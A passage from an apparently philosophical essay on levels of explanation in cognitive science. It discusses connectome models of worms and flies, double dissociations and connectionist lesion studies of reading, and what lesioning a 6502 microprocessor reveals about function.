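Later the program crashed because it needed more memory than was available and the operating system shut it down. Neither the rules of chess nor the physics of transistors would help the owner much here.

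These cases suggest that a lower layer matters to a capability if changing it, with the layer above held fixed, changes the capability. Compiling the chess program instead of interpreting it changes its speed but not its choice of moves, so the interpreter matters to the first but not the second. Smashing the processor would affect the chess, but it wouldn't hold the layer above fixed, because the program would stop running.

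Now suppose the owner gives the program one minute per move and lets it search as far ahead as it can. The interpreted version examines 120,000 positions, which is enough to search three half-moves ahead but not four, which takes about 840,000. The compiled version examines 6 million, so it finds the threat and saves the knight. The interpreter now affects how well the program plays, although both versions have the same chess code.

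The result of the test also depends on what we include in the description of the upper layer. If we add "examines 2,000 positions a second" to the description of the chess program, then any interpreter that keeps this speed will produce the same play, whatever its other details. So when a lower layer turns out to matter, an investigator can either move the whole explanation down a layer or find the one fact that the upper description lacked and add it. The second option is often much less work.

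### Lycan against a single line between software and hardware

The philosopher William Lycan argued in 1987 that no single line divides a thinking system into mind as software and brain as hardware. Johnson (2009) sets out and criticises this argument in *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities*.

According to Lycan, nature has many levels, and we can describe a thing at any level by its function or by its structure, meaning its parts one level down. Those parts have functions and smaller parts of their own, so whether a description counts as functional or structural depends on the level we start from.

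Lycan illustrates this with a made-up face recogniser. Its parts include an analyser that codes the features of a face and a "librarian" that looks for a match in memory. The analyser might consist of a projector, which lays a grid over the face, and a scanner, which codes each square as 0 or 1. The scanner contains a light meter, which contains light-sensitive chemicals. The scanner is structure to someone studying the analyser, but to someone studying the light meter it is the function the light meter helps to perform.

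Johnson objects that Lycan runs two kinds of hierarchy together. In one, each level contains the next, as a cell contains molecules and molecules contain atoms. In the other, the levels are different descriptions of the same thing, as when a stretch of DNA is also a gene and a carrier of hereditary information. Johnson thinks that psychological capabilities are related to brain activity in this second way. Breaking a function into simpler functions will never arrive at neurons, so at some point someone has to identify which neurons perform which function.

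Lycan's main point holds even though Johnson is right that a capability isn't a large object with neurons as its smallest pieces, just as a chess program isn't a large object made of interpreters. The same interpreter is software to someone who designs processors and a machine to someone who writes chess programs. An investigator who dismissed it as mere hardware would never find out why the timed program lost its knight.

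### How detailed a copy of a brain would have to be

Evolution has already produced something like the test. *The functional unity of special science kinds* (Weiskopf, 2020) compares the physiology of early vision across species and argues that different physical mechanisms have converged on the same functions at several levels. Where this is true, the mechanism can change without changing the function it implements.

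The most explicit list of candidate levels comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a study of what it would take to copy a particular brain in software. They distinguish simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from emulation, which also reproduces the causal process inside. Their list, adapted from one by the workshop participant John Fiala, has eleven levels:

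| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information and operations on it, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | Neurons or groups of neurons, by their average activity |
| 4 | Individual spikes and the changing states of synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
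| 8 | How proteins join into complexes |
| 9 | Where in the cell the complexes are |
| 10 | Single molecules and their random behaviour |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

An emulation could stop at one of these levels only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that events on a larger scale aren't sensitive to the details of events on a much smaller one. One can predict how a laser's light grows and fades without following each atom, but a model of a turbulent fluid has to include the small eddies. If brains have no scale separation at any level, they can't be emulated. Experimenters have influenced an animal's decisions about what it senses by stimulating a single neuron, which is some reason to worry.

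Noise in the brain makes it easier to model, because a model can leave out details whose effects are smaller than the noise. Even a system of three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow until a copy and its original behave differently. But brains work despite a good deal of internal noise. If a model's errors are smaller than that noise, its behavior would be practically indistinguishable from something the brain might have done anyway.

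In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, participants favoured levels 4 to 6. Two people were more optimistic about higher-level models, and two thought that parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first. These were informed guesses, since nobody had the technology. Their answers also depended on what the copy was supposed to do. Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to an individual brain would take at least level 4, and others thought at least level 5.

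### What the worm's wiring leaves out

Small animals offer better evidence, because researchers can compare a model built at one level with the real nervous system. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and anatomists had mapped most of its connectome, or wiring diagram, by 1986. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, a later analysis of the map, says that wiring is probably necessary for understanding function but might not be sufficient.

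Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the worm's wiring predicts how its neurons respond to one another. In 113 living worms, they used light to activate one neuron at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all pairs in the head. They then simulated the same stimulations in a model built from the connectome. Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but over all pairs the model did worse than guessing the average response every time (its *R*² was below 0, where 1 would be perfect).

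The model may have predicted poorly because it had the right connections but the wrong strengths. The team therefore fitted the strength and sign of every connection to the measurements, without allowing any new connections. The predictions improved but were still poor.

Part of the explanation is that neurons also communicate without synapses. They release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to other cells. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lacked a protein needed for most of this release. The neuron RID has few, weak outgoing connections, and the wiring model predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. In normal worms, activating RID produced strong responses in all three types, but in the mutants these responses were weaker or absent. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed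 to communicate only in this way.

If the mutation leaves the wiring unchanged, this experiment is close to the test, because the chemistry changes and signals spread differently. But the worms were immobilised, and this strain is sluggish even when free to move. The experiment measured the responses of neurons, so we can't use it to determine which of the worm's capabilities depend on the peptides.

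The result doesn't mean that a model of the worm has to track every molecule. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* combines anatomy, gene expression and biochemistry into a draft map of which neurons can send peptide signals to which others. Modellers could add this second, "wireless" network to the wired one, just as we added a speed to the description of the chess program.

Recordings of neural activity can also provide information missing from the wiring diagram. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a model of about 15 neurons that control crawling and are driven by more than 100 others. Whole-brain recordings constrain the model's parameters. It reproduces the worm's seemingly random switches between crawling forwards and backwards.

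### What the fly's wiring predicts

Research on fruit flies makes a better case for wiring. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled 127,400 neurons of the adult brain at roughly level 4 of Sandberg and Bostrom's list. Every neuron follows the same rule. Incoming spikes raise or lower its voltage in proportion to the number of synapses, the voltage leaks away over time, and the neuron fires if it rises 7 millivolts above rest. With the published settings, about 160 excitatory synapses must be active at once to make a resting neuron fire. The team took everything except the strength per synapse from earlier studies or the connectome.

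Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons drove MN9, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis to feed. The team then activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, in both the model and living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would trigger the movement, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 that it predicted would not, 4 did. That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, although a model that always answered "no" would have got 92 right. Across all 164 predictions the team could check, 91 per cent were right, but the fairer figure is 84 per cent, which leaves out this experiment.

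The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress MN9, although researchers had thought these neurons attracted flies to food. In living flies, activating them suppressed feeding on weak sugar solution but not on strong, a difference the model had also predicted.

Some of the model's errors point to facts about the brain that it leaves out. All neurons in the model are silent until something drives them, so a neuron that works by inhibiting others has nothing to inhibit. Another neuron that the model got wrong, Usnea, seems to work through neuropeptides, since blocking a gene needed to make them had the same effect as silencing the neuron.

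Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, applied the same rule and settings to 172,433 neurons of a fly's brain and nerve cord. They chose 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour and wrote down in advance what would count as success. Seven passed outright, including the effects of sugar and bitter tastes and part of the escape response. Four passed only in part or with additions, and four failed.

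In a real fly, the neuron that triggers an escape jump connects to the jump muscle's motor neuron partly through electrical junctions, which the connectome doesn't include. The simulated pathway worked once the team added a connection to stand in for them. Steering neurons turn a walking fly by reducing leg activity on one side, which is impossible in a network with no background activity. When the team added some, one of these neurons passed the test and another narrowly failed.

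A model can fail for reasons other than lacking a lower level. In this model, an odour activated 68 per cent of the Kenyon cells, neurons involved in learning about smells, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a fly. This happened mainly because the model makes one class of synapse far too strong, and reducing those synapses to 15 per cent of their strength brought the activity close to the normal range. The model also treats the cell that normally keeps Kenyon cells quiet as excitatory, because the software that predicts each neuron's transmitter misclassified it. That is a mistake about the fly at the level the model already describes.

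Minnick and colleagues also ran the network in a simulated body. It reached 95 per cent of the odour sources hidden behind walls, against 18 per cent for a version with shuffled connections. But the network supplied only a value for how attractive the odour was, and a hand-written rule computed each turn from the difference in odour between left and right. When the team fixed the attractiveness value close to its normal level, the shuffled version reached 2.55 of 3 sources on average in a simpler arena, up from 0.10. So the experiment shows that the real wiring can evaluate an odour, but provides little evidence about how a fly works out which way to turn.

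Comparisons with shuffled wiring can also favour the real wiring because the model may have been tuned to it. In Shiu and colleagues' model, sugar drove MN9 in all 100 runs with the real wiring and in 1 of 100 with shuffled connection strengths. But they had chosen the strength per synapse so that sugar would drive MN9 with the real wiring, and they used the same value in the shuffled models. Their results held up when they changed this value by 30 per cent, but that doesn't show how well a shuffled model could do with a value chosen for it.

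In a model of how flies remember odours, Liu (2026, *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*) found that accuracy was 0.09 higher with the real wiring from the Kenyon cells than with a shuffled version, even when each had its own best settings. When Liu allowed only settings consistent with recordings from flies, accuracy was 0.09 lower with the real wiring. The result depended on which subtype of Kenyon cell was most active. With the mix of subtypes that the recordings imply, the model with the real wiring couldn't learn at all, and since flies can, it must be missing something.

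Other results held whatever settings Liu chose. Keeping the dopamine signals for reward and punishment separate helped learning, and a model of the fly's sense of direction needed the real pattern of connections to keep a stable heading. The wiring matters for these capabilities under a wide range of assumptions about the underlying physiology, but whether the wiring from the Kenyon cells matters depends on the physiology.

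The number of levels that matter therefore depends on the capability and on the question. Wiring and the sign of each synapse are usually enough to predict which neurons will make a fly extend its proboscis, but not to explain how it steers or jumps, or how signals spread through a worm. The evidence is fairly good, but it comes from two small animals and mostly from reflexes and simple learning. It doesn't establish how many levels an explanation of reading aloud would need. Nobody has a synapse-by-synapse map of a whole human brain, so researchers who study human readers can't hold the wiring fixed while changing what lies beneath it. They have had to rely on cruder changes, such as strokes and head injuries, which damage cells, connections and chemistry at once.

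## Inferring separate subsystems from selective impairments

After brain damage, a patient known as KT could read aloud every made-up word and every regular word (one that follows the usual spelling rules) in a test, but only 47 per cent of irregular words like "yacht". Another patient, WB, could read 90 per cent of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives the pair as a classic example of the evidence from which psychologists infer separate subsystems. Each patient seems to have lost an ability that the other still has, which suggests that reading aloud involves at least two subsystems.

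Cognitive neuropsychologists, who study the normal mind through the effects of brain damage, argue in the same way about memory, language and vision. They distinguish three patterns of impairment, which the invented scores below illustrate. Suppose healthy adults score about 98 per cent on both tasks.

| Patient | Irregular words | Made-up words |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 35% |
| Ben | 95% | 40% |
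| Cara | 45% | 96% |

Ana shows an association because she is impaired on both tasks. Ben shows a single dissociation because he is impaired on one task and roughly normal on the other. Ben and Cara together form a double dissociation because her pattern is the reverse of his.

We can infer little from Ana's scores. One subsystem may handle both kinds of word, or her injury may have destroyed two separate subsystems that happen to lie side by side in the brain.

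Ben may struggle with made-up words only because they are harder to read than irregular ones. Suppose all reading draws on one system. A healthy reader has 100 units of some resource that damage reduces, an irregular word needs 30 units, and a made-up word needs 60. If damage leaves Ben with 50 units, he can read irregular words but not made-up ones. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, compare this to a person with a damaged knee who can walk but not run, even though both use the knee.

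On this explanation, no amount of damage could produce Cara's scores, because on these figures anyone with the 60 units needed for a made-up word has more than enough for an irregular one. This is why psychologists have valued double dissociations highly.

### Patients who differ only in severity

If the definition is too loose, a single system can produce a double dissociation. Suppose Dan scores 90 per cent on irregular words and 65 per cent on made-up ones, while Eve scores 15 and 40. Dan does better on irregular words than on made-up ones, and Eve shows the reverse, but Eve scores lower than Dan on both. Damage to the same system, mild in Dan and severe in Eve, could produce this pattern if performance on irregular words held up under mild damage and then collapsed, while performance on made-up words fell steadily. Psychologists call a pattern with this kind of explanation a resource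 artefact.

The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice showed in 1988 how to exclude such cases. Davies explains in *Double Dissociation* that each patient must do significantly better than the other on one of the two tasks. Ben scores 95 to Cara's 45 on irregular words, and she scores 96 to his 40 on made-up words. If both scores depended only on how much of one system was left, and losing more of it never helped, the patient with more left would do at least as well as the other on both tasks.

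KT and WB seem to show this crossover, since KT was far better at made-up words and WB at real ones. The comparison isn't exact, because WB's 90 per cent is for real words in general and KT's 47 per cent is for irregular words only.

### The premises of the inference

The argument from a double dissociation to separate subsystems depends on five premises:

1. One patient reads made-up words well and irregular words badly, another does the reverse, and their scores cross over.
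2. Before their injuries, both patients had the same architecture for reading.
3. The injuries removed or weakened parts of that architecture without adding new ones.
4. The parts that escaped damage went on working as before.
5. Damage to different parts explains the scores better than any rival explanation.

The conclusion is that normal readers have one part that matters more for irregular words and another that matters more for made-up words. The two tasks could still share almost everything. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater imagines studying digestion without knowing anatomy. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. The same system digests both foods, and only some small chemical steps differ, but we might conclude from these two people that each food has its own digestive system.

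Psychologists use the term universality for the assumption that people share one architecture. Under this assumption, people can differ in how well each part works but not in which parts they have. This assumption is hard to check because researchers rarely have a patient's scores from before the injury. If Ben had always recognised words as wholes and had never been good at sounding out new ones, a mild injury could make him look as if he had lost a subsystem.

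The assumption that damage only subtracts is compatible with some recovery because, as Davies points out, a patient who finds a new way to do a task may be using old parts in a new way. But then the scores depend partly on which tasks have a workaround. In another of Chater's examples, people use their legs and right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone who injures the right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write with it. Someone who injures a leg can write sitting down but can't reach the fruit. This is a double dissociation between tasks that normally use the same parts.

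This assumption fits children's brains especially badly, because children go on learning after the damage. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained a single network to produce the past tenses of regular and irregular verbs. An intact network got all of them right. When they removed 80 per cent of the connections before training, the network learned 75 per cent of the regular verbs and 22 per cent of the irregular ones. When they instead made the network miss the regular ending 60 per cent of the time, as a child with poor hearing for faint sounds might, it learned 38 per cent of the regular verbs and 97 per cent of the irregular ones. Each change impaired a different kind of verb more, even though the network has no separate part for either kind. McClelland and Lupyan do not offer this as a realistic model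 of actual children, whose hearing problems would also affect irregular verbs.

The assumption that damage has only local effects can also fail. People with visual apraxia recognise an object they see, and some can name it, but they can't show how to use it. They can make the right gesture if they hear the object's name instead. There may be two routes from seeing an object to acting on it, one through knowledge of what the object is and a direct one from its shape. If so, someone who had lost only the direct route should still be able to produce the gesture through the other.

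In *Cognitive Neuropsychology and Computational Modelling*, Humphreys, Heinke and Yoon describe a network with two routes for choosing an action, which suggests why damage might not stay local. When they damaged the direct route, it sent noisy signals that disrupted the choice of action, even though the other route was intact. When the network received only the object's name, the damaged route sent no signals and the network chose correctly. A damaged part can therefore do more harm than a missing one, and someone who assumed that damage stays local would look for the fault in the wrong place.

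### One route or two for reading aloud

Psychologists call KT's condition surface dyslexia and WB's phonological dyslexia. The dual-route model, which Max Coltheart and others developed, explains both. A lexical route looks up the pronunciation of a known word as a whole, and a rule-based route assembles a pronunciation from the usual sounds of the letters. KT's lexical route is damaged, so KT pronounces irregular words as if they were regular, rhyming "pint" with "mint". WB's rule-based route is damaged, so WB can read only words the lexical route already contains.

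Defenders of single-route models deny that reading needs a separate store for irregular words. Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland showed in 1989 that one network could learn to pronounce both regular and irregular words. Training the network on one word changes connections it also uses for other words. In Bullinaria's reading model, training on "dint" improved the network's pronunciation of "tint", training on "pint" made it worse, and training on "comb" had little effect. Because training on one regular word improves the pronunciation of similar ones, the network learns regular words faster, and its outputs for them can change more before it makes an error.

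When damage shrinks all the margins between correct and incorrect pronunciations, the network usually misreads irregular words first. It tends to pronounce them as if they were regular, because the regular pronunciation is usually the nearest wrong answer. A single damaged network can therefore reproduce surface dyslexia, including its typical errors, without having a separate lexical route.

Phonological dyslexia is much harder to explain with these models. A network pronounces made-up words using the regularities it has learned from real ones, and those regularities survive damage best. Bullinaria found that his single-route models could produce the pattern of surface dyslexia but not that of phonological dyslexia.

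One response is that patients like WB read real words through their meanings, which made-up words don't have. But Humphreys and colleagues point out that some people with phonological dyslexia seem to have a poor understanding of irregular words that they can pronounce. Bullinaria also trained a network on spelling, sound and meaning together, and it tended to reach meanings through sounds. This makes it less natural to suppose that anyone could read well through meaning alone. Anyone who gives this response still accepts a second route, and disagrees with the dual-route model only about what that route does.

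The two routes don't have to run in parallel, either. Bullinaria notes that some researchers have explained the same scores with subsystems that work in sequence. Any arrangement in which each patient could lose a different part would be compatible with the double dissociation, so we can't tell from the scores alone how the subsystems are connected.

### A double dissociation without the expected parts

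The best-known counterexample concerns reading concrete words, such as "rope", and abstract ones, such as "role". The patient PW could read 67 per cent of concrete words but only 13 per cent of abstract ones, whereas the patient CAV could read 55 per cent of abstract words but only 36 per cent of concrete ones. Some researchers have argued from this double dissociation that the brain has separate subsystems for the two kinds of word.

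In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut showed that a network without such subsystems could produce the same pattern. The network came from earlier work on deep dyslexia, a disorder in which people make errors of meaning, such as reading "forest" as "tree". It maps a word's spelling to its meaning, then its meaning to its pronunciation (Plaut and Shallice, 1993, *Deep Dyslexia*). Its 32 letter units send signals through 10 intermediate units to 98 units that stand for features of meaning. The meaning units send signals through another 10 intermediate units to 61 units for speech sounds.

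Ten "clean-up" units exchange signals with the meaning units. If the letters produce only roughly the right pattern of meaning, the clean-up units push it towards the exact meaning of a known word. The sound units have their own clean-up units. The network learned 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, and pronounced all of them correctly before any damage. The only built-in difference between the two kinds of word was that concrete words had more features of meaning, on the theory that people can say more about a concrete thing, such as a rope, than about an abstract one, such as a role.

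Plaut and Shallice then removed a random share of the connections at one site at a time. They did this 50 times for each site and each degree of damage, and averaged the results. Three of these lesions are enough to show the pattern:

| Connections removed | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of those from letters to intermediate units | 88.6% | 69.0% |
| 20% of those from letters to intermediate units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
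| 70% of those from meaning to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

The last two rows form a double dissociation, and the scores cross over as Shallice's test requires. Damage between the letters and the intermediate units impaired abstract words more than concrete words, as in PW. Severe damage to the clean-up connections impaired concrete words more, as in CAV, but moderate damage there produced no reliable difference between the two. The need for severe damage may fit CAV, whose reading was very poor at first.

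According to Plaut and Shallice, concrete words engage the clean-up units strongly because they have many features. The clean-up units can often recover a concrete word when the signal from its letters is weak. Abstract words get less of this support and depend more on the direct path from the letters. When the clean-up units are mostly disconnected, concrete words lose this support, but the direct path can still handle many abstract words.

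Recordings from the undamaged network partly supported this explanation. Concrete words drove most clean-up units fully on or fully off, while abstract words left many of them near the middle of their range. But before clean-up, concrete words were already better organised by meaning than abstract ones, whereas Plaut and Shallice had considered that the reverse might be true.

Bullinaria thinks the disagreement over whether this is a double dissociation without separate subsystems is mostly about the word "module", since the two sites plainly contribute to different degrees to the two kinds of word. Someone could correctly conclude from the scores that the network had two parts with different jobs, but not that it had one part for concrete words and another for abstract words, because every word uses both the direct path and the clean-up units. The second conclusion wrongly assumes that the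 system divides its work by the experimenter's categories. Dennett had a similar worry about dividing memory into a workspace and a store.

A more serious problem is that two patients with opposite impairments might have damage to the same part. According to Malharin and colleagues, Plaut found that random damage to either of the network's pathways could produce either deficit, although damage to each pathway usually produced a particular one.

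Malharin and colleagues tested this on a simpler network, with one set of connections from spelling to meaning and another among the units for meaning. They trained 10 versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, then made 10 copies of each version to get 100 simulated patients. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning usually affected abstract words more, but at every level of damage some patients showed the reverse. Damage among the meaning units almost always affected concrete words more.

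This is only a partial replication, and the standard was lenient. The simulated patients did not have to read aloud, and a patient counted towards the double dissociation if the meanings it gave for one kind of word were further from correct than those it gave for the other. Many psychologists would require a larger difference in a real patient.

### Small networks and extreme cases

Some double dissociations in networks happen because the networks are too small. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network with 16 intermediate units to copy eight-digit strings of ones and zeros. For 32 of the 256 possible strings, the exceptions, it had to flip the last three digits. Cutting one connection produced errors on 0.4 per cent of the regular strings and 50 per cent of the exceptions. Cutting another produced errors on 41.5 per cent of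 the regular strings and none of the exceptions.

The network had so few connections that losing a single one could badly damage its handling of regular strings or of exceptions, depending on the connection, even though it had no separate part for either. We shouldn't expect this of a brain, which presumably has many neurons to spare.

Bullinaria reports in *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems* that when he and Chater scaled up their networks in 1995, making each unit's contribution smaller, the apparent double dissociations became single ones, in which regular items always survived damage better than exceptions. Avoiding the apparent double dissociations can take tens or even hundreds of times as many intermediate units as the task strictly needs. This supports the traditional inference from double dissociations to separate subsystems, since it suggests that a large system whose parts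 all share the work won't produce a double dissociation by accident.

Bullinaria later found an exception. He gave a network with 100 intermediate units about 30 times as much practice on irregular items as on regular ones, so that frequency made up for irregularity. Light damage affected mostly the regular items, and heavy damage mostly the irregular ones. When he compared removing units with removing connections, he could find degrees of damage at which the scores crossed over.

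This took a careful balance between two factors and two kinds of damage, and Bullinaria asks whether this setup is too unnatural to matter. It may not be, because irregular words tend to drop out of a language or become regular unless people use them often, so real languages contain something like the balance he had to create by hand.

Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, attribute double dissociations to chance. They trained a network with 200 intermediate units to form plurals and past tenses, then damaged it in 1,065 different ways, each time removing a random 3 per cent of its connections. Although the lesions were equally severe, their effects varied widely, and scores for each kind of word formed a rough bell curve, with most lesions near the middle and a few at the extremes. Some lesions spared regular verbs and badly affected irregular nouns, and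 others did the reverse.

If brains are like this, we should expect to find double dissociations once we test enough patients. Most people with head injuries have a mixture of problems, but researchers publish papers about those with unusually clear deficits. Two such patients from opposite tails of one distribution will look like evidence for two subsystems.

The argument is a good reason to ask how many patients researchers saw before they found a striking pair. But the simulation probably exaggerates the role of chance. Juola and Plunkett damaged the network at the stage of training when it performed worst, because they expected it to be most sensitive then. The undamaged network also got only 20 of the 26 irregular nouns right, so each noun it lost lowered its score by five per cent of that baseline. And showing that chance can produce a difference between two scores doesn't show that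 it can leave someone able to read 90 per cent of real words and no made-up ones.

### Evidence rather than proof

Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, wrote that it was needed for "conclusive proof" that a function was specific to one area of the brain. His definition required the two patients to have damage in different places, but later psychologists dropped that requirement. There are now several counterexamples to the inference, so it fails if it is meant as a proof.

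Davies replies that cognitive neuropsychologists, like other scientists, infer the best explanation of the evidence and don't need to prove that it is the only possible one. He accepts that a double dissociation can come from two parts that both contribute to both tasks, as in Plaut's network, or from a system with no distinct parts. For example, one person may be blind at 9 degrees from the centre of vision but not at 15 degrees, and another the reverse, although the cells that cover those two places don't belong to different subsystems. For Davies, the question is how far the patients' scores should shift our confidence from one available theory to another.

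In the 1960s, the dominant theory of memory was that new information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient HM could repeat six digits but could not form lasting memories of new events. This fitted the theory, because he could have lost something that only long-term memory needs. Then Elizabeth Warrington studied KF, who could recall only the first of two digits but learned new pairs of words normally. Shallice called this "theoretically impossible" when she first told him about it.

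HM and KF form a double dissociation, but only KF's case contradicted the old theory. Psychologists moved towards theories in which information can reach long-term memory without going through the short-term store for spoken material.

Another patient, GR, similarly upset theories of reading. Most psychologists thought that readers had to convert print into sound before they could understand it. GR read "daughter" as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman". "Hangman" shares no speech sounds with "guilty", so GR must have got some of the meaning from the print without first working out the sound. Here the evidence was the kind of error, and no second patient was necessary.

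Chater rejects double dissociation as a principle of inference, but he argues that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if a whole class of models can't reproduce it. His example is phonological dyslexia. This makes WB more important than KT in the dispute about reading aloud, because damaged single-route networks reproduce KT's pattern easily but have great trouble with WB's. The objection that one task may just be harder is also weaker here. Irregular words are harder than made-up words for these networks, so difficulty can't explain why a reader would lose made-up words but keep irregular ones.

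The strength of this evidence depends on which models researchers have built. A new kind of single-route network that reproduced WB's scores would weaken the case for two routes, even if we learned nothing new about WB.

### Reversed association

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process could produce both single and double dissociations, and proposed a stricter test called reversed association. It requires that performance on two tasks rises or falls together between one pair of conditions, but rises on one task and falls on the other between another pair. The conditions might be different patients, lesions or amounts of practice.

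Let *p* be the level at which a single process is working, and suppose that the scores on the two tasks depend only on *p*:

*t*₁ = *g*₁(*p*) and *t*₂ = *g*₂(*p*)

Suppose also that *g*₁ and *g*₂ are monotonic, so that each score moves in only one direction as *p* increases. The two scores then always rise and fall together if both increase with *p*, and always move in opposite directions if one increases and the other decreases. A single process cannot produce both patterns, so a reversed association, which contains both, rules out every model of this kind.

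Shallice's cross-over test needs only the second finding, but it makes the extra assumption that both scores improve as *p* increases. Dunn and Kirsner's test allows for a task that gets easier when a process weakens, as might happen if the process was distracting.

Plaut and Shallice's network passes the stricter test. Scores for concrete and abstract words both fell when damage to the connections from the letters increased from 5 to 20 per cent. Compared with that 20 per cent lesion, the severe clean-up lesion produced a lower score for concrete words and a higher score for abstract words. From these scores, we could correctly infer that more than one process was involved, but not that one of them was clean-up.

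A reversed association does not require the processes to be independent of each other. Dunn and Kirsner thought it did, but *Beyond Existence*, by Kadlec and van Rooij, gives a counterexample. In a slightly adjusted version of it, one process works at level *p* and another at level 1 − *p*², so the first completely determines the second. The score on one task is the sum of the two levels, and the score on the other rises with *p*. As *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the first score rises from 1.16 to 1.25, but as *p* goes on to 0.8, it falls back to 1.16. The two scores therefore rise together at first and then move in opposite directions, which is a reversed association.

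The test also rules out fewer systems than the term "single-process models" might suggest. It rules out only those in which one number describes everything about the system's condition that matters for both tasks. Juola and Plunkett's network is a single mechanism in the ordinary sense, but lesions of the same severity moved its scores in many different directions, so no single number describes its condition after damage. A reversed association between two of its tasks would be easy to find, but would not show that the network had a separate part for either task.

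## What destroying a part shows about its function

Psychologists use double dissociations to work out whether a capability involves more than one subsystem. A lesion also seems to show more directly what a particular part does. Suppose a stroke destroys a small area of a reader's left temporal lobe, and afterwards she can't read "yacht" aloud.

Without further premises, the lesion supports at most the claim that the patient needs the damaged area in order to read. Saying that the area "reads words" could also be a claim about location, that reading happens there, or about function, that the area performs a particular operation such as looking up the stored pronunciations of known words.

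In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagines researchers who have never seen a computer. One of them collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, picks out the few whose only problem is with the display, and finds that they all have damage to the video card. She rightly concludes that the display depends on the video card, but she has learned nothing about how the card produces a picture. If she had studied computers that could no longer play chess, she might have found damage to the power supply, which chess depends on even though no part of the chess-playing happens there.

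A stroke may cut fibres that only pass through the damaged area, so the reader's problem could come from a lost connection between two healthy areas, even if the damaged area itself isn't necessary for the task. Any claim that the area is necessary also covers only this task and the methods she has for doing it.

A part may still contribute even if a lesion to it has no effect. Both kidneys filter blood, but people can live healthily after losing either because one is enough. To discover this by experiment, a researcher would have to remove both.

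To infer what a part does from evidence that it is necessary, an investigator needs to assume that the other parts still work normally and that the lost part did more than keep them running. The investigator also needs a hypothesis about the part's function that predicts which errors will occur. If the damaged area looked up stored pronunciations, the patient should still be able to read the made-up word "blick" aloud, but might pronounce "yacht" to rhyme with "matched". If the area stored letters temporarily while other areas processed them, the patient should have more trouble with long words than short ones, whether real or made up.

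Knowing that a part is necessary is still useful. Brain imaging can show that an area is active while someone reads, but not that reading depends on that activity. According to *Causal mapping of human brain function* (Siddiqi, Kording and colleagues, 2022), neuroscience moved away from causal inference when imaging displaced the study of lesions.

### Breaking a microprocessor one transistor at a time

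*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested several neuroscience methods, including lesions, on a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Other researchers had already removed the casing with acid, photographed the chip through a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulation is accurate enough to run the original games.

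Jonas and Kording damaged one transistor at a time and then tried to start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They counted a game as working if it drew its first frame.

| Effect of the damage | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game stopped | 1,565 |
| One game stopped | 186 |
| Two games stopped | 200 |
| All three games stopped | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

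Some of the 186 transistors stopped only *Donkey Kong* when they were destroyed. It would be wrong to infer from the lesions that these are "Donkey Kong transistors", because the chip's designers finished it years before anyone wrote the game. Its transistors form small circuits that do simple jobs, such as adding two binary digits, for whatever program is running.

Such a circuit could matter to only one game. Suppose a fault stops the chip from carrying a 1 into the sixteens column when it adds binary numbers. A game that adds 7 and 5 still gets 12, since that sum doesn't need the carry, but a game that adds 9 and 8 gets 1 instead of 17. If the second game was using the sum to locate its next instruction in memory, it will probably crash. The circuit has the same function in both games, but only one needs it before the first frame, so different transistors would look specialised with a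 different set of games.

The 1,565 transistors that could be damaged without stopping any game aren't necessarily idle either. Because nobody played the games, this group would include a transistor that a game needs only when the player scores points. It would also include a transistor whose job another circuit can do. To check for pairs in this group that back each other up, Jonas and Kording would have had to test about 1.2 million pairs.

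Also, their lesions forced each transistor permanently on instead of removing it, so it could send a wrong signal to other circuits. As with the damaged route in the model of visual apraxia, a faulty part may do more harm than a missing one. Some of the 1,560 transistors that stopped every game might therefore be less important than they seem.

### The other methods and the comparison with brains

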